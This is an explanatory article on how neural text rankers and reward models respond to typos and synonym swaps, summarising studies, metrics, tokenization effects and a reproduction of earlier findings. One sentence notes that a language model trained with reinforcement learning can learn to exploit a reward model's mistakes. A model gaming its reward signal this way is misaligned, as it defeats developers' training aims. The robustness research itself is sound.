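# Robustness of neural text rankers to typos and synonym substitution, and training-time augmentation as a remedy

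## Neural text rankers and how their robustness is tested

A text ranker is a model that scores texts and orders them by score. Search engines use rankers to decide which passages to show for a query, and AI developers use them to pick the best of several responses from a language model. For decades rankers mostly counted the words that a query and a text shared. Neural networks pre-trained on large amounts of text began to replace this approach in 2019, according to *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025). These neural rankers match meaning as well as wording, so a query about a bald spot can find a passage that says "hair loss" instead.

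Neural text rankers also react to changes that a human reader hardly notices. One wrong letter in a query, or a synonym for one of its words, can lower the rank of the relevant passage. A common remedy is augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of the training texts, such as misspelled queries, to the training data and keep the original labels. How much this helps depends on the ranker, the kind of change and, to a surprising degree, how the experimenters measured the drop in ranking quality.

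### Input and output

A neural text ranker takes a query and a passage and returns a number, the relevance score. For example, one standard test set includes the query "what is durable medical equipment consist of" (grammar as in the original). For this query, a passage that lists wheelchairs and hospital beds should score higher than one that explains how hospitals buy their supplies. The ranker scores every candidate passage, and sorting the passages by score gives the ranking. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding 3 to every score would not change the ranking.

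Ranking AI responses works the same way, with a prompt in place of the query. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean," with two responses to rank. One is "Dolphin and shark." The other is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The first should score higher because the second names three animals instead of two.

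### Kinds of ranker

BM25, the classic keyword method, is still the usual baseline. It adds up a contribution from each word t that the query q and the passage d share:

BM25(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl) )

Here f(t) is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, IDF(t) is a weight that grows as the word gets rarer in the collection, and |d| / avgdl is the passage's length relative to the average. The constant k₁ (typically 1.2 to 2.0) controls how quickly the gain from repeating a word levels off, and b (typically 0.5 to 0.8) controls how much length counts against a passage. A query word that is missing from the passage, such as the misspelling "mdeical", adds nothing to the sum.

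A learned sparse retriever, such as SPLADE, keeps this word-by-word form but uses a neural network to set the weights. It turns each text into a vector with one weight for each of the tens of thousands of vocabulary entries, and nearly all the weights are zero. Search software built for BM25 can handle these vectors with little change.

A dense retriever, also called a dual encoder or bi-encoder, encodes the query and the passage separately as short vectors and scores the pair by the similarity of the two vectors. Each vector typically has 768 numbers when the underlying network is BERT (Google's 2018 language model), and its individual positions do not correspond to words. Training moves each query's vector closer to that of its relevant passage and further from those of other passages. Search is fast because the system can compute all passage vectors in advance and encode only the query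 when a user types it. ColBERT, a variant, keeps one vector per token (a word or piece of a word) and adds up the best match for each query token.

A cross-encoder reads the query and passage together as one sequence, so every token of the query can interact with every token of the passage, and a final layer turns the result into one score. This gives better rankings than encoding the query and passage separately and comparing their vectors. But the model can't process passages before the query is known, so each query-passage pair requires a full pass through the network.

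More recent dense retrievers replace BERT with a large language model such as Llama, Mistral or Qwen. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models now dominate the main retrieval benchmarks. In BERT each token can attend to the whole text, whereas in a generative model a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Only the last token can attend to the whole text, so these retrievers usually use its internal vector to represent the text ("last-token pooling"). Many also put a short description of the task before the query. Large language models can also serve as re-rankers, either after fine-tuning or from a prompt that lists the candidate passages.

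The last kind is the reward model, which scores an AI system's response to a prompt. Its training data consist of pairs of responses in which people or automatic checks have marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula, named after Bradley and Terry, for the probability that response y₁ beats y₂:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) )

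where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Training raises this probability for the chosen responses. Developers then use the scores to filter data, to select the best of several responses, or as the signal that a language model learns to increase during reinforcement learning. In that last use a reward model's mistakes do not stay put, because the language model can learn to exploit them.

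### Retrieval, then re-ranking

Running a cross-encoder on each of several million passages for every query would be too slow, so large search systems work in two stages. A fast retriever (BM25, learned sparse or dense) searches the whole collection and returns a few hundred or a thousand candidates. A slower re-ranker, usually a cross-encoder, then sorts them into the final order.

A re-ranker cannot recover a passage that the retriever missed, so when a typo in the query ruins the final ranking, either stage may be the cause. Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) separated the two effects in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*. They ran seven ranking methods on queries that they had altered without changing the meaning, with BM25 supplying the top 100 candidates for the neural re-rankers. Effectiveness fell by about 20% on average when both stages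 received the altered query, and by 9% when only the re-ranker did. Roughly half of the loss thus came from the first stage, but the re-rankers were also fragile themselves.

### What counts as robust

In experiments on typos and synonyms, a ranker is robust if changes that preserve the meaning of the text leave its ranking unchanged. This definition can be made exact in two ways that are not equivalent.

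One definition of robustness, from the survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), compares a ranker's average quality on an original test set and an altered one. Quality is a measure M computed over the top K results. A ranker is δ-robust if the two averages differ by at most δ, a tolerance that depends on the application. The definition covers only the top K because users rarely look further down.

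For reward models, Wu and colleagues instead test whether the higher-scoring response in each pair still scores higher after the change. They test the order rather than the raw scores because a change might justify a lower score. Wrapping a response in quotation marks, for example, arguably makes its style worse, but if both responses get the same quotation marks, their order should not change.

An average score can hide ranking changes that a pairwise test would catch. Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, found about 300 queries for which their dense retriever ranked the relevant passage higher with a typo than without one, mostly because the typo was in an unimportant word. In an average, these gains offset losses on other queries. A pairwise test, by contrast, counts even a switch from the wrong order to the right one as a failure.

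The broader framework comes from *Are Neural Ranking Models Robust?* (2021), in which Wu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three aspects of robustness: how much performance varies across individual queries, how well a model handles kinds of query or document absent from training, and how well it withstands adversarial operations. They class typos as adversarial, calling them a "query attack", but note that users make such attacks unintentionally. Liu and colleagues keep the three-part scheme but limit the adversarial part to deliberate manipulation, and they mention poor-quality queries under unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues use intent to separate typos and paraphrases from malicious attacks.

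For measurement, how the experimenter picks the change matters more than the intent behind it. In a random test, a program picks the word and the edit at random, and the result estimates how much ordinary sloppy typing will degrade the ranking. In a worst-case test, a search tries many permitted edits against the ranker and keeps the one that changes the ranking most. The worst case is by definition at least as bad as the average over the same set of edits, and a ranker can do well on the random test and badly on the worst-case test. Penha and colleagues chose changes that users would naturally make. Like theirs, the 28 transformations in *reWordBench* were fixed in advance without reference to any particular model, though some are adversarial in spirit. *reWordBench* predicts that transformations targeted at a specific ranker would do more damage.

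### Making typos and synonyms

Real typos are scarce in the standard test collections, probably because the people who built them cleaned most of them out. (One survivor is "sydeny climate".) Experimenters therefore manufacture them. Zhuang and Zuccon use five generators, which they illustrate on the query "search typo":

| Generator | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | adds a random letter | search tyapo |
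| Delete | removes a character | search tpo |
| Substitute | replaces a character with a random letter | search type |
| Swap neighbours | exchanges two adjacent characters | search tyop |
| Adjacent key | replaces a character with one next to it on the keyboard | search typi |

The third example shows a weakness of the method, since a random letter can turn the word into another real word and change the meaning.

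Studies also differ in how many typos they add, so a reported 20% loss on typos means little without that number. Zhuang and Zuccon alter one word per query and skip words of three letters or fewer. Wu and colleagues, in their 2021 experiments, test one edit and then two, leaving the first and last letters unchanged because people can read words whose inner letters are jumbled. BM25's average score fell by 23.3% with one edit and by 44.4% with two. The character edits in *reWordBench* are much denser, with a swap in half of all words, or an insertion, deletion or substitution in 30% of them.

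Synonyms come mainly from WordNet, a hand-built database that groups English words by shared meaning, or from word vectors. With WordNet, a program can take the first synonym listed for a word; with vectors, it takes the nearest neighbour. Ordinary word vectors put antonyms close together, since "hot" and "cold" occur in similar sentences, so Penha and colleagues use "counter-fitted" vectors, adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. On the query about durable medical equipment, WordNet changed "durable" to "long lasting", and the vector method changed "medical" to "medicinal". Neither method accounts for context, and one swap in the same study turned "dark energy" into "blackness energy". Penha and colleagues checked the results by hand and restored the original query wherever a swap had failed, so their averages for synonyms understate the damage. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers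 Worth Their Cost?* (2026) still uses WordNet, applying one to three replacements per query.

### Measures and test collections

MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank, is an average over queries. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant passage, or 0 if no relevant passage is in the top ten.

nDCG@10 takes all of the top ten into account and allows for degrees of relevance. Each result earns a gain according to how relevant it is, divided by log₂(rank + 1), so a passage at rank 1 keeps its full gain and the same passage at rank 3 keeps half. The sum, divided by the sum for the best possible ordering, lies between 0 and 1.

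Recall@1000 is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first thousand results. It suits the retrieval stage, which is meant to put relevant passages on the short list.

The drop rate turns any of these into a measure of robustness:

drop rate = (score on clean text − score on perturbed text) / score on clean text

Wu, Zhang and colleagues define it with the opposite sign, so their losses are negative, while Li and colleagues report losses as positive numbers. From here on, a positive number means a loss.

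Suppose a typo moves the only relevant passage from rank 2 to rank 5. The reciprocal rank falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a drop of 60%, while nDCG@10 falls from 0.63 to 0.39, a drop of 39%. Recall@1000 does not change. Drop rates from different measures are therefore not comparable, even for the same ranker and the same typo.

Reward models have a simpler measure, accuracy. In *RewardBench* (2024), this is the percentage of comparisons in which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, so guessing gives 50%. For most of their prompts, Malik and colleagues set one good response against three bad ones, which lowers the guessing level to 25%. *reWordBench* reports the drop in accuracy in percentage points, not as a share of the clean score, so its figures can't be compared directly with relative drops.

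Three collections recur in the search experiments:

- MS MARCO, from Microsoft, has 8.8 million passages, about 503,000 training queries and 6,980 development queries on which researchers usually test. Queries average about six keywords.
- TREC DL'19, the 2019 deep learning track of the Text Retrieval Conference, has only 43 test queries, with much fuller relevance judgements.
- ANTIQUE has 200 test queries, all of them questions that call for an explanation or opinion and not a single fact. They are about twice as long as those of TREC DL'19.

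TREC DL'19 has only 43 queries, so a single query can noticeably change the average score. Penha and colleagues report that misspelling "theraderm" as "thrraderm" in the query "what is theraderm used for" lowered a BERT re-ranker's nDCG@10 from 1 to 0. That drop lowers the TREC DL'19 average by 0.023, but it would barely change the average over a query set as large as MS MARCO's.

Incomplete judgements are another possible source of error. Assessors label only some of the passages, and the usual scoring treats unlabelled passages as irrelevant. If a perturbed query retrieves good passages that nobody judged, the ranker's score can drop even though its results are still good. Penha and colleagues counted the judged documents in the top ten and found slightly more of them after the perturbations (4.3% more on TREC DL'19, 0.4% more on ANTIQUE), so missing judgements do not explain the drops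 they measured.

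## How a typo changes a ranking

A typo does its damage before the neural network computes anything. The network can't read letters, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's tokenizer, WordPiece, has about 30,000 entries, and most common English words have their own entry. For any other word, WordPiece takes the longest entry that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on to the end. Two hash marks in front of a piece show that it continues a word. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "communicates", which becomes communicate and ##s. WordPiece splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into nat, ##ue and ##e. It keeps "weird" whole but splits "wierd" into wi, ##er and ##d.

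The network then looks up a vector for each token in a table that it learned during training. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) give the example of the word "information" in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*. The correct spelling is a single token with one vector, but the misspelling "infromation" becomes four tokens (in, fr, oma and tion), whose four vectors together look very different from the original one.

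A dense retriever combines the token vectors into a single query vector. The typo changes this vector, but the passage vectors stay the same. A cross-encoder has no separate query vector, but it has to relate "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion" to a passage that contains the single token "information". In both kinds of ranker, the typo changes the scores of different passages by different amounts. Suppose the relevant passage scores 0.82 and another passage scores 0.80. If the typo lowers the relevant passage's score by 0.08 and the other's by 0.03, the other passage ranks higher.

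### Why word pieces do not solve the problem

When Zhuang and Zuccon ran their first typo experiments in 2021, researchers generally expected BERT-based rankers to cope well. BM25 gets nothing from a misspelled word, but WordPiece can split almost any string into smaller pieces, so the network still receives some input. Nobody had tested whether that input was enough to rank documents well.

A typo sometimes leaves the pieces of the correct word intact. In *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) point out that WordPiece splits "robustnessd" into robust, ##ness and ##d. The extra letter in this example is at the end of the word. WordPiece works from left to right, so an error near the start can change every piece after it.

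The new pieces can also mislead the network. Some, like "nat", have meanings of their own. Others are so rare that the model hardly trained on them. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which can split into "ass" and "sembly", and "sembly" is rare in ordinary text. BERT also had little chance to learn which words these odd sequences of pieces stand for. *Typos-aware Bottlenecked Pre-Training for Robust Dense Retrieval* (Zhuang, Shou and colleagues, 2023) notes that BERT's pre-training text, such as Wikipedia and books, contains few misspellings. MS MARCO, on which developers usually fine-tune their rankers, also contains few.

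Zhuang and Zuccon (2022) measured how much of the input one typo changes. They made ten misspelled versions of the MS MARCO development queries, with one typo per query and none in stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"), and counted the tokens that differed from the clean query. Every misspelled query differed by at least one token, about 77% by two or three and 12% by only one. The clean queries average seven tokens, so one typo typically changes 29% to 43% of the input. The more tokens a typo changed, the less similar the vectors of the clean and misspelled queries were, and the further MRR fell.

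Real misspellings also end up far from the correct words. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, describes a test of two French versions of BERT on misspelled words from real documents, 100 from each of three fields. The experimenters measured the cosine similarity between the tokens of each misspelled word and those of its correct form, which is 100% for vectors that point the same way. The similarity averaged 19% for legal texts, 27% for emails and 39% for medical texts.

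The choice of tokenizer makes some difference. *TokSuite* (2025) compared language models with different tokenizers and found that models whose tokenizers keep whole words together tended to be more vulnerable to noise. With such a tokenizer, a typo such as "doctro" for "doctor" breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, while a tokenizer that always uses small pieces splits the two spellings more similarly. But developers can't simply swap the tokenizer of a trained model. In the *Noisy Text Data* experiments, BERT did worse when given whole words or short character sequences instead of word pieces, because its vocabulary lacks most of those units.

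Zhuang and Zuccon's results suggest that the tokenizer is only part of the problem, though they call it the root cause. They trained a retriever whose encoder reads characters instead of word pieces. Without typos in its training, it scored an MRR@10 of 0.159 on misspelled queries, against 0.136 for the ordinary BERT retriever. Both scored about 0.33 on clean queries. The shortage of misspelled text in training probably explains much of the remaining gap between clean and misspelled queries.

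### How large the damage is

Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) measured how much typos reduce ranking effectiveness under standard training, with no typos added to the training queries. They put one typo into each MS MARCO development query, repeating this for each of their five typo generators. The table shows MRR@10.

| Queries | BM25 | Dense retriever | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.187 | 0.296 | 0.379 |
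| Insert | 0.125 | 0.140 | 0.257 |
| Delete | 0.118 | 0.154 | 0.257 |
| Substitute | 0.120 | 0.137 | 0.250 |
| Swap neighbours | 0.122 | 0.137 | 0.240 |
| Adjacent key | 0.117 | 0.137 | 0.246 |
| Average with a typo | 0.120 | 0.141 | 0.250 |
| Average drop rate | 35.8% | 52.3% | 34.0% |

The dense retriever lost more than half its score. On clean queries it led BM25 by 0.109, and on misspelled ones by only 0.021. The cross-encoder lost about the same share as BM25 but still scored twice as high. The kind of typo hardly mattered, although the dense retriever coped slightly better with deleted letters. (Adding typos to the training queries reduced these losses but did not remove them.)

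These typos could fall on stopwords of four letters or more, where they often do no harm. When Zhuang and Zuccon kept typos out of stopwords in 2022, BM25 fell from 0.187 to 0.095 (49%), and a dense retriever trained on harder examples fell from 0.325 to 0.136 (58%). Two dense retrievers with more elaborate training, ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2, lost 39% and 44%, although neither was designed to handle typos.

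For the same study, the researchers also collected 60 real misspelled queries from an AOL search log, each with a human correction. On these, the dense retriever's nDCG@10 was 0.722 with the correct spelling and 0.283 with the typo, a drop of 61%. BM25's dropped by 60%. The same dense retriever's score dropped by 51% on TREC DL'19 with artificial typos, so artificial typos do not seem to exaggerate the problem. However, 60 queries is a small sample, and the researchers picked equal numbers of four kinds of typo instead of following their frequency in the log.

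Misspelling a query lowers ranking quality more than rewording it in other ways. In the experiments of Penha and colleagues on TREC DL'19, a misspelling lowered nDCG@10 by 0.25 on average across seven rankers, while swapping two words lowered it by less than 0.01.

### Errors passed on from the first stage

Part of the cross-encoder's 34.0% loss in the 2021 experiment came from the dense retriever that supplied its candidates. The retriever's Recall@1000 fell from 0.940 to 0.712 when the queries contained typos. Most MS MARCO queries have one relevant passage, so that passage was missing from the candidates for about 29% of the misspelled queries, compared with 6% of the clean ones.

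A rough calculation separates the two effects. Dividing the cross-encoder's MRR@10 by the first stage's recall gives its average score on the queries where the relevant passage was available:

- clean queries: 0.379 / 0.940 = 0.403
- misspelled queries: 0.250 / 0.712 = 0.351

On this estimate, the cross-encoder itself lost about 13%, and the first stage caused roughly 70% of the total drop. The 13% is probably too low, because the relevant passage is more likely to reach the short list when the typo is in an unimportant word. The cross-encoder was therefore tested mostly on milder typos.

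The dense retriever and BM25 had almost the same Recall@1000, at 0.712 and 0.696. Zhuang and Zuccon had chosen the dense retriever for the first stage because they expected BM25 to miss the relevant passages for misspelled queries.

A ranking error caused by a typo can also lead to a wrong answer when a language model uses the retrieved passages to answer a question. *How You Ask Matters!* (2026) tests systems in which the language model decides when to search. With a dense retriever and Llama-3.1-8B, spelling errors in the questions lowered one such system's accuracy from 37.6% to 23.0% on a set of multi-step questions, and from 27.6% to 17.6% on a set of simpler ones. Some of this loss may not come from retrieval, because the language model also receives the misspelled question.

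### Which word contains the typo

In the query "Where was president Lincoln born?", a typo in "Lincoln" may ruin the ranking, while a typo in "was" does little harm. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested this with three test sets that differ in which words can get a typo. The first allows typos in any word, and the second only in words that are not stopwords. The third allows them only in runs of words that the question shares with its relevant passage, such as "president of the united states" in a question about the First World War. These runs are mostly names. Each eligible word had a 20% chance of a typo, which is about one typo per MS MARCO query when every word is eligible. The table gives the results for a dense retriever with standard training on MS MARCO.

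| Where the typos fall | MRR@10 | Drop rate | Recall@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No typos | 0.281 | – | 0.934 |
| Any word | 0.151 | 46% | 0.740 |
| Words other than stopwords | 0.118 | 58% | 0.662 |
| Words shared with the relevant passage | 0.105 | 63% | 0.597 |

The order was the same on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. The share of questions with an answer in the top five passages fell from 67.3% without typos to 49.5%, 40.6% and 38.9% in the three typo settings.

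The retriever also did worse when the misspelled word was rare in the training questions. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas use this to explain why typos in names hurt retrieval so much, since the names in test questions often differ from those in training. But rare words also tend to determine what a question is about, so low frequency may not be the cause by itself.

They therefore measured a word's importance directly, as its IDF (the rarity weight from BM25) divided by the sum of the IDFs of all the words in the question. Then they tried deleting the misspelled word before the search. This worked very well for unimportant words, but for important words it was worse than leaving the typo in, so the pieces of the misspelled word must still carry some of its meaning.

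The same pattern appears outside ranking. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested BERT on judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion. One typo in the word that most influenced the model's answer cut accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%. A typo in a random word cut it to 86.1%, and one in the least influential word to 91.7%.

Names are also hard because a dense retriever compares meanings, and nothing guarantees that it will place two spellings such as "Montegomery" and "Montgomery" close together, as *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) points out. A search method that compares short runs of characters matches them easily, though it can't connect "OKC" with "Oklahoma City". The study therefore combines the two methods, taking 30 candidates from each. With only the 30 dense candidates, accuracy fell on every test of name matching. The real typo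 in "sydeny climate" is also in a name, and Zhuang and Zuccon's dense retriever with standard training did not find the relevant passage among its first 1,000 results.

### How language models repair broken words

Large language models often answer correctly despite typos, so they must somehow recover the intended word. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for the parts of the network that do this. They studied general text-generating models (Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5), not rankers.

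In one study, a model had to name the word that matches a definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The test used only definitions that the model had already answered correctly, with a random letter or digit inserted into the most important token, which can turn "young" into "youneg". With one such typo, accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the smallest Gemma 2 model (2 billion parameters) and to 95% for the largest (27 billion).

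A typo changes the spelling of a word and also the number of tokens in it. To tell these effects apart, Tsuji and colleagues added a control, in which they spelled the word correctly but cut it into as many tokens as the misspelled one. "Youneg" has the tokens you and neg, so the control for "young" might be y and oung. They then scored each neuron in the network:

score = activation on the typo − the larger of (activation on the clean text, activation on the control)

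A neuron that reacts to any broken-up word gets a low score, because it is also active on the control. The 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores were called "typo neurons". All the models had many of these in their middle layers, which earlier research links to the use of wider context. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers.

Switching off the typo neurons in the smallest Gemma 2 model lowered its accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons made no real difference. Switching off the typo neurons also lowered accuracy on clean definitions, from 100% to 84%. These neurons therefore contribute to general language processing rather than only correcting typos, and Tsuji and colleagues interpret the result the same way. Their method also can't distinguish neurons that repair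 a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs.

They ran a similar search for attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. The heads that reacted to typos spread their attention over more of the text instead of concentrating on particular tokens. But in the two larger Gemma 2 models, switching off random heads did more harm than switching off the typo-sensitive ones, so the role of these heads in the repair is less clear.

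The newer dense retrievers that Li and colleagues test may have the same machinery, because they are based on models of this type. It may help them less, though, if the repair depends on context, because a six-word search query provides little.

The other reason is that a model can answer correctly without fully undoing the effect of the typo. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the internal vectors of general language models on clean and misspelled Korean questions. Typos moved the vectors in a characteristic direction whether or not the model answered correctly. A model that writes an answer can still be right despite this shift, as long as it picks the right words, but a dense retriever outputs the vector itself, so any remaining shift directly affects the scores.

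### Noise in documents

Documents contain errors too, for example from the software that turns scanned pages into text. An error in a passage can affect every query that should retrieve that passage, but a single typo changes a smaller share of a passage's tokens than of a query's, because passages are much longer.

Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025), in *SAGE*, tested five commercial embedding models (which turn text into vectors, as dense retrievers do) on 18 altered versions of each document in a group of standard search collections. They measured how much of the original nDCG@10 remained, where 1 would mean no loss. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large did best of the five at 0.457, the weakest scored 0.389, and BM25 scored 0.240.

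These numbers do not measure how much typos in documents harm ranking. Only three of the 18 alterations change characters. One deletes every tenth character, one capitalises letters at random, and one replaces letters with digits, such as "e" with "3". Twelve others insert filler text or remove up to half of the document. The remaining three shuffle the words, shuffle the sentences, or add and remove negations. Some of these change the meaning or delete the answer, so a good ranker should lower the document's score.

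SAGE also lowers the scores by combining the results with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the worst cases. If a model kept 90% of its quality under 17 alterations and 10% under the last, its ordinary average would be 0.86 but its harmonic mean would be 0.62. The altered copies also go into the same collection as the originals. If the copies do not inherit the original's relevance label, a ranker loses points for correctly treating them as equivalent.

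Another test in SAGE isolates the character changes better. It checks whether a document scores as more similar to a copy with character noise than to its own summary, and more similar to the summary than to a copy with shuffled text or other changes of meaning. The best embedding model scored 0.319 out of 1, and text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011. Counting the character edits between the two texts scored 0.333, slightly better than any of the embedding models. But deleting every tenth character damages roughly every second word, which is far more damage than one typo per query. SAGE has no test with only a few typos in a document, so the effect of ordinary typos in passages is still unclear.

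## How a synonym swap changes a ranking

A synonym swap gives a ranker a different, correctly spelled word whose meaning the network learned in training, whereas a typo leaves it with fragments of a word. In the query about durable medical equipment, for example, "durable" became "long lasting". Both new words are common, so the tokenizer is unlikely to split them into odd pieces. The scores still change because the query now means something slightly different.

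Whether a synonym swap should change the ranking depends on the rest of the query. In a review of a pair of boots, "durable" and "long lasting" mean nearly the same thing. But "durable medical equipment" is also a category in American health insurance, which covers wheelchairs, hospital beds and other equipment for use at home. "Long lasting medical equipment" could come from a hospital buyer who wants beds that don't wear out, and a passage about the service life of hospital beds would be a reasonable result. A ranker that moves this passage up is arguably responding correctly to the new wording, but it still loses points because the experimenters keep the relevance labels that assessors gave for the original query.

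Typos rarely cause this difficulty. Anyone who reads "mdeical" knows which word the user meant, so the right ranking stays the same. But someone who reads "long lasting medical equipment" can't tell that a word was replaced. Researchers testing synonyms therefore have to confirm that their swaps kept the meaning before they count a changed ranking as a mistake.

Synonym swaps matter in practice because people often choose different words for the same need. Penha and colleagues studied a dataset in which crowd workers read a short story about someone who needs information and then wrote a query for it. The workers wrote an average of 57.7 different queries per story. In a sample of query pairs, rewording (such as "cures for a bald spot" and "cures for baldness") was the most common difference, at 33% of the changes.

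### How many swaps keep the meaning

Penha and colleagues checked the altered queries by hand and counted a query as valid if it kept the meaning of the original and differed from it in the intended way. The table shows how many passed for the four methods that change the wording.

| Method | TREC DL'19 (43 queries) | ANTIQUE (200 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| First synonym in WordNet | 16 (37%) | 71 (36%) |
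| Nearest word by vector similarity | 27 (63%) | 124 (62%) |
| Translation into German and back | 23 (53%) | 93 (47%) |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 26 (60%) | 105 (53%) |

The count of invalid queries also includes those the method returned unchanged, for instance because WordNet had no synonym. But many swaps were wrong, often because they broke up a fixed term. One turned "what is a active margin" into "what is a active border", although "active margin" is a geological term for the edge of a continent where two plates meet.

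The judgement is also not always clear-cut. Penha and colleagues report that changing "why do criminals practice crime" to "why do criminals practice misdemeanour" raised BERT's nDCG@10 by 0.13. A misdemeanour is a minor crime, so another checker might have rejected this query. On the related task of sorting query pairs by type of change, the annotators reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Paraphrasing was one of the two types on which they disagreed most.

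Similar problems affect research on synonym attacks, in which a program replaces words until a model gives a wrong answer. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) examined attacks on classifiers, including a BERT model that sorts news stories into four topics. One attack, PWWS, takes its replacements from WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS draws on all the senses together. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means "express a good opinion of", and "commend" is a fair substitute. PWWS would also consider "urge", which belongs to another sense of "recommend".

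Chiang and Lee looked at 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in successful attacks. Only 20% of the replacements matched the sense of the original word, and 75% were synonyms of a different sense of that word. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, which usually made the sentence ungrammatical. PWWS fooled the classifier on 57% of the test stories, but much of that success came from sentences whose meaning had changed.

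Attacks that don't use WordNet did worse at finding synonyms. Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest neighbours of each attacked word, using the same kind of vectors as Penha and colleagues. On average, these included about 0.2 synonyms in the right sense and one in a wrong sense. WordNet records no relation between the original word and about 27 of the candidates. When BERT filled in the blank instead, the 30 candidates included only 0.08 synonyms in the right sense.

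These rates don't carry over directly to the search experiments. An attack keeps whichever replacement changes the classifier's answer, which probably favours words that alter the meaning. Penha and colleagues took only the nearest neighbour, which is usually a much better candidate than the thirtieth. Chiang and Lee used a program to identify word senses and WordNet as the standard, so they would have rejected some replacements that a human reader accepts.

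Automatic filters also let through swaps that change a sentence's meaning. Many attacks accept a swap only if the vectors representing the old and new sentences are similar enough. Chiang and Lee found that this similarity mostly stayed above 0.80 even when they replaced up to ten words with random common ones, and attacks often set their threshold at 0.85 or lower. Antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. A filter that compares the two words instead of the sentences caught antonyms and random words, but it was only slightly better than chance at telling synonyms for the word's intended sense from synonyms for its other senses.

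### The TREC DL'19 result and its reproduction

Penha and colleagues reported large losses from synonym swaps for their two strongest re-rankers, BERT and T5 (a Google language model used here as a cross-encoder). Hagen, Scells and Potthast (2024), in *Revisiting Query Variation Robustness of Transformer Models*, reran the experiment with the same code after updating the software libraries and fixing a few errors. The table compares the nDCG@10 scores.

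| Queries | BERT, original | BERT, reproduction | T5, original | T5, reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC DL'19, clean | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| TREC DL'19, nearest word | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| TREC DL'19, WordNet | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| ANTIQUE, clean | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ANTIQUE, nearest word | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| ANTIQUE, WordNet | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

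On TREC DL'19, WordNet swaps originally lowered BERT's score by 31% and T5's by 22%. In the reproduction, BERT's score fell by about 6%, and T5 scored slightly higher than on the clean queries. None of the four synonym losses on this collection remained statistically significant.

Both teams used the same trained T5 model and the same test queries, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the gap for T5. BERT had to be retrained, so small differences were likely there. All the reproduction's typo scores on TREC DL'19 were within 0.01 of the originals, so it was not more lenient in general. Hagen and colleagues note the synonym discrepancy but do not find its cause.

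A little arithmetic suggests that the original figures were too low. Wherever a swap had failed, Penha and colleagues say they put the original query back, so 27 of the 43 queries in the WordNet test should have kept their clean scores. The whole drop in BERT's average, 0.1975, would then come from the other 16 queries:

0.1975 × 43 / 16 = 0.53

Each valid swap would have lowered BERT's score by 0.53 on average, when its clean average was only 0.64. A typo lowered it by about 0.27. A valid synonym seems unlikely to do twice as much harm as a misspelling. The original averages may have included some of the failed swaps by mistake, but that would probably have lowered the ANTIQUE scores too, and T5's scores on ANTIQUE hardly changed in the reproduction.

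So the TREC DL'19 figures no longer support the claim that a valid synonym badly damages a neural re-ranker, but 16 swaps are too few to show that re-rankers are robust. Hagen and colleagues also tested SBERT, a small dense retriever. Its score fell from 0.70 to 0.58 with WordNet swaps, but even that drop was not statistically significant.

The reproduction confirmed the losses on ANTIQUE. BERT's clean score fell from 0.42 to 0.29 after Hagen and colleagues corrected an error by Penha and colleagues, who had trained it on some of the test questions. But its relative loss from WordNet swaps was about the same, at 23% before the correction and 24% after. Losses in the reproduction ranged from 15% to 24% across both rankers and both kinds of swap, and all were statistically significant. ANTIQUE also has 71 valid WordNet swaps and 124 valid nearest-word swaps, so its results are much better evidence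 than those from the 16 swaps on TREC DL'19.

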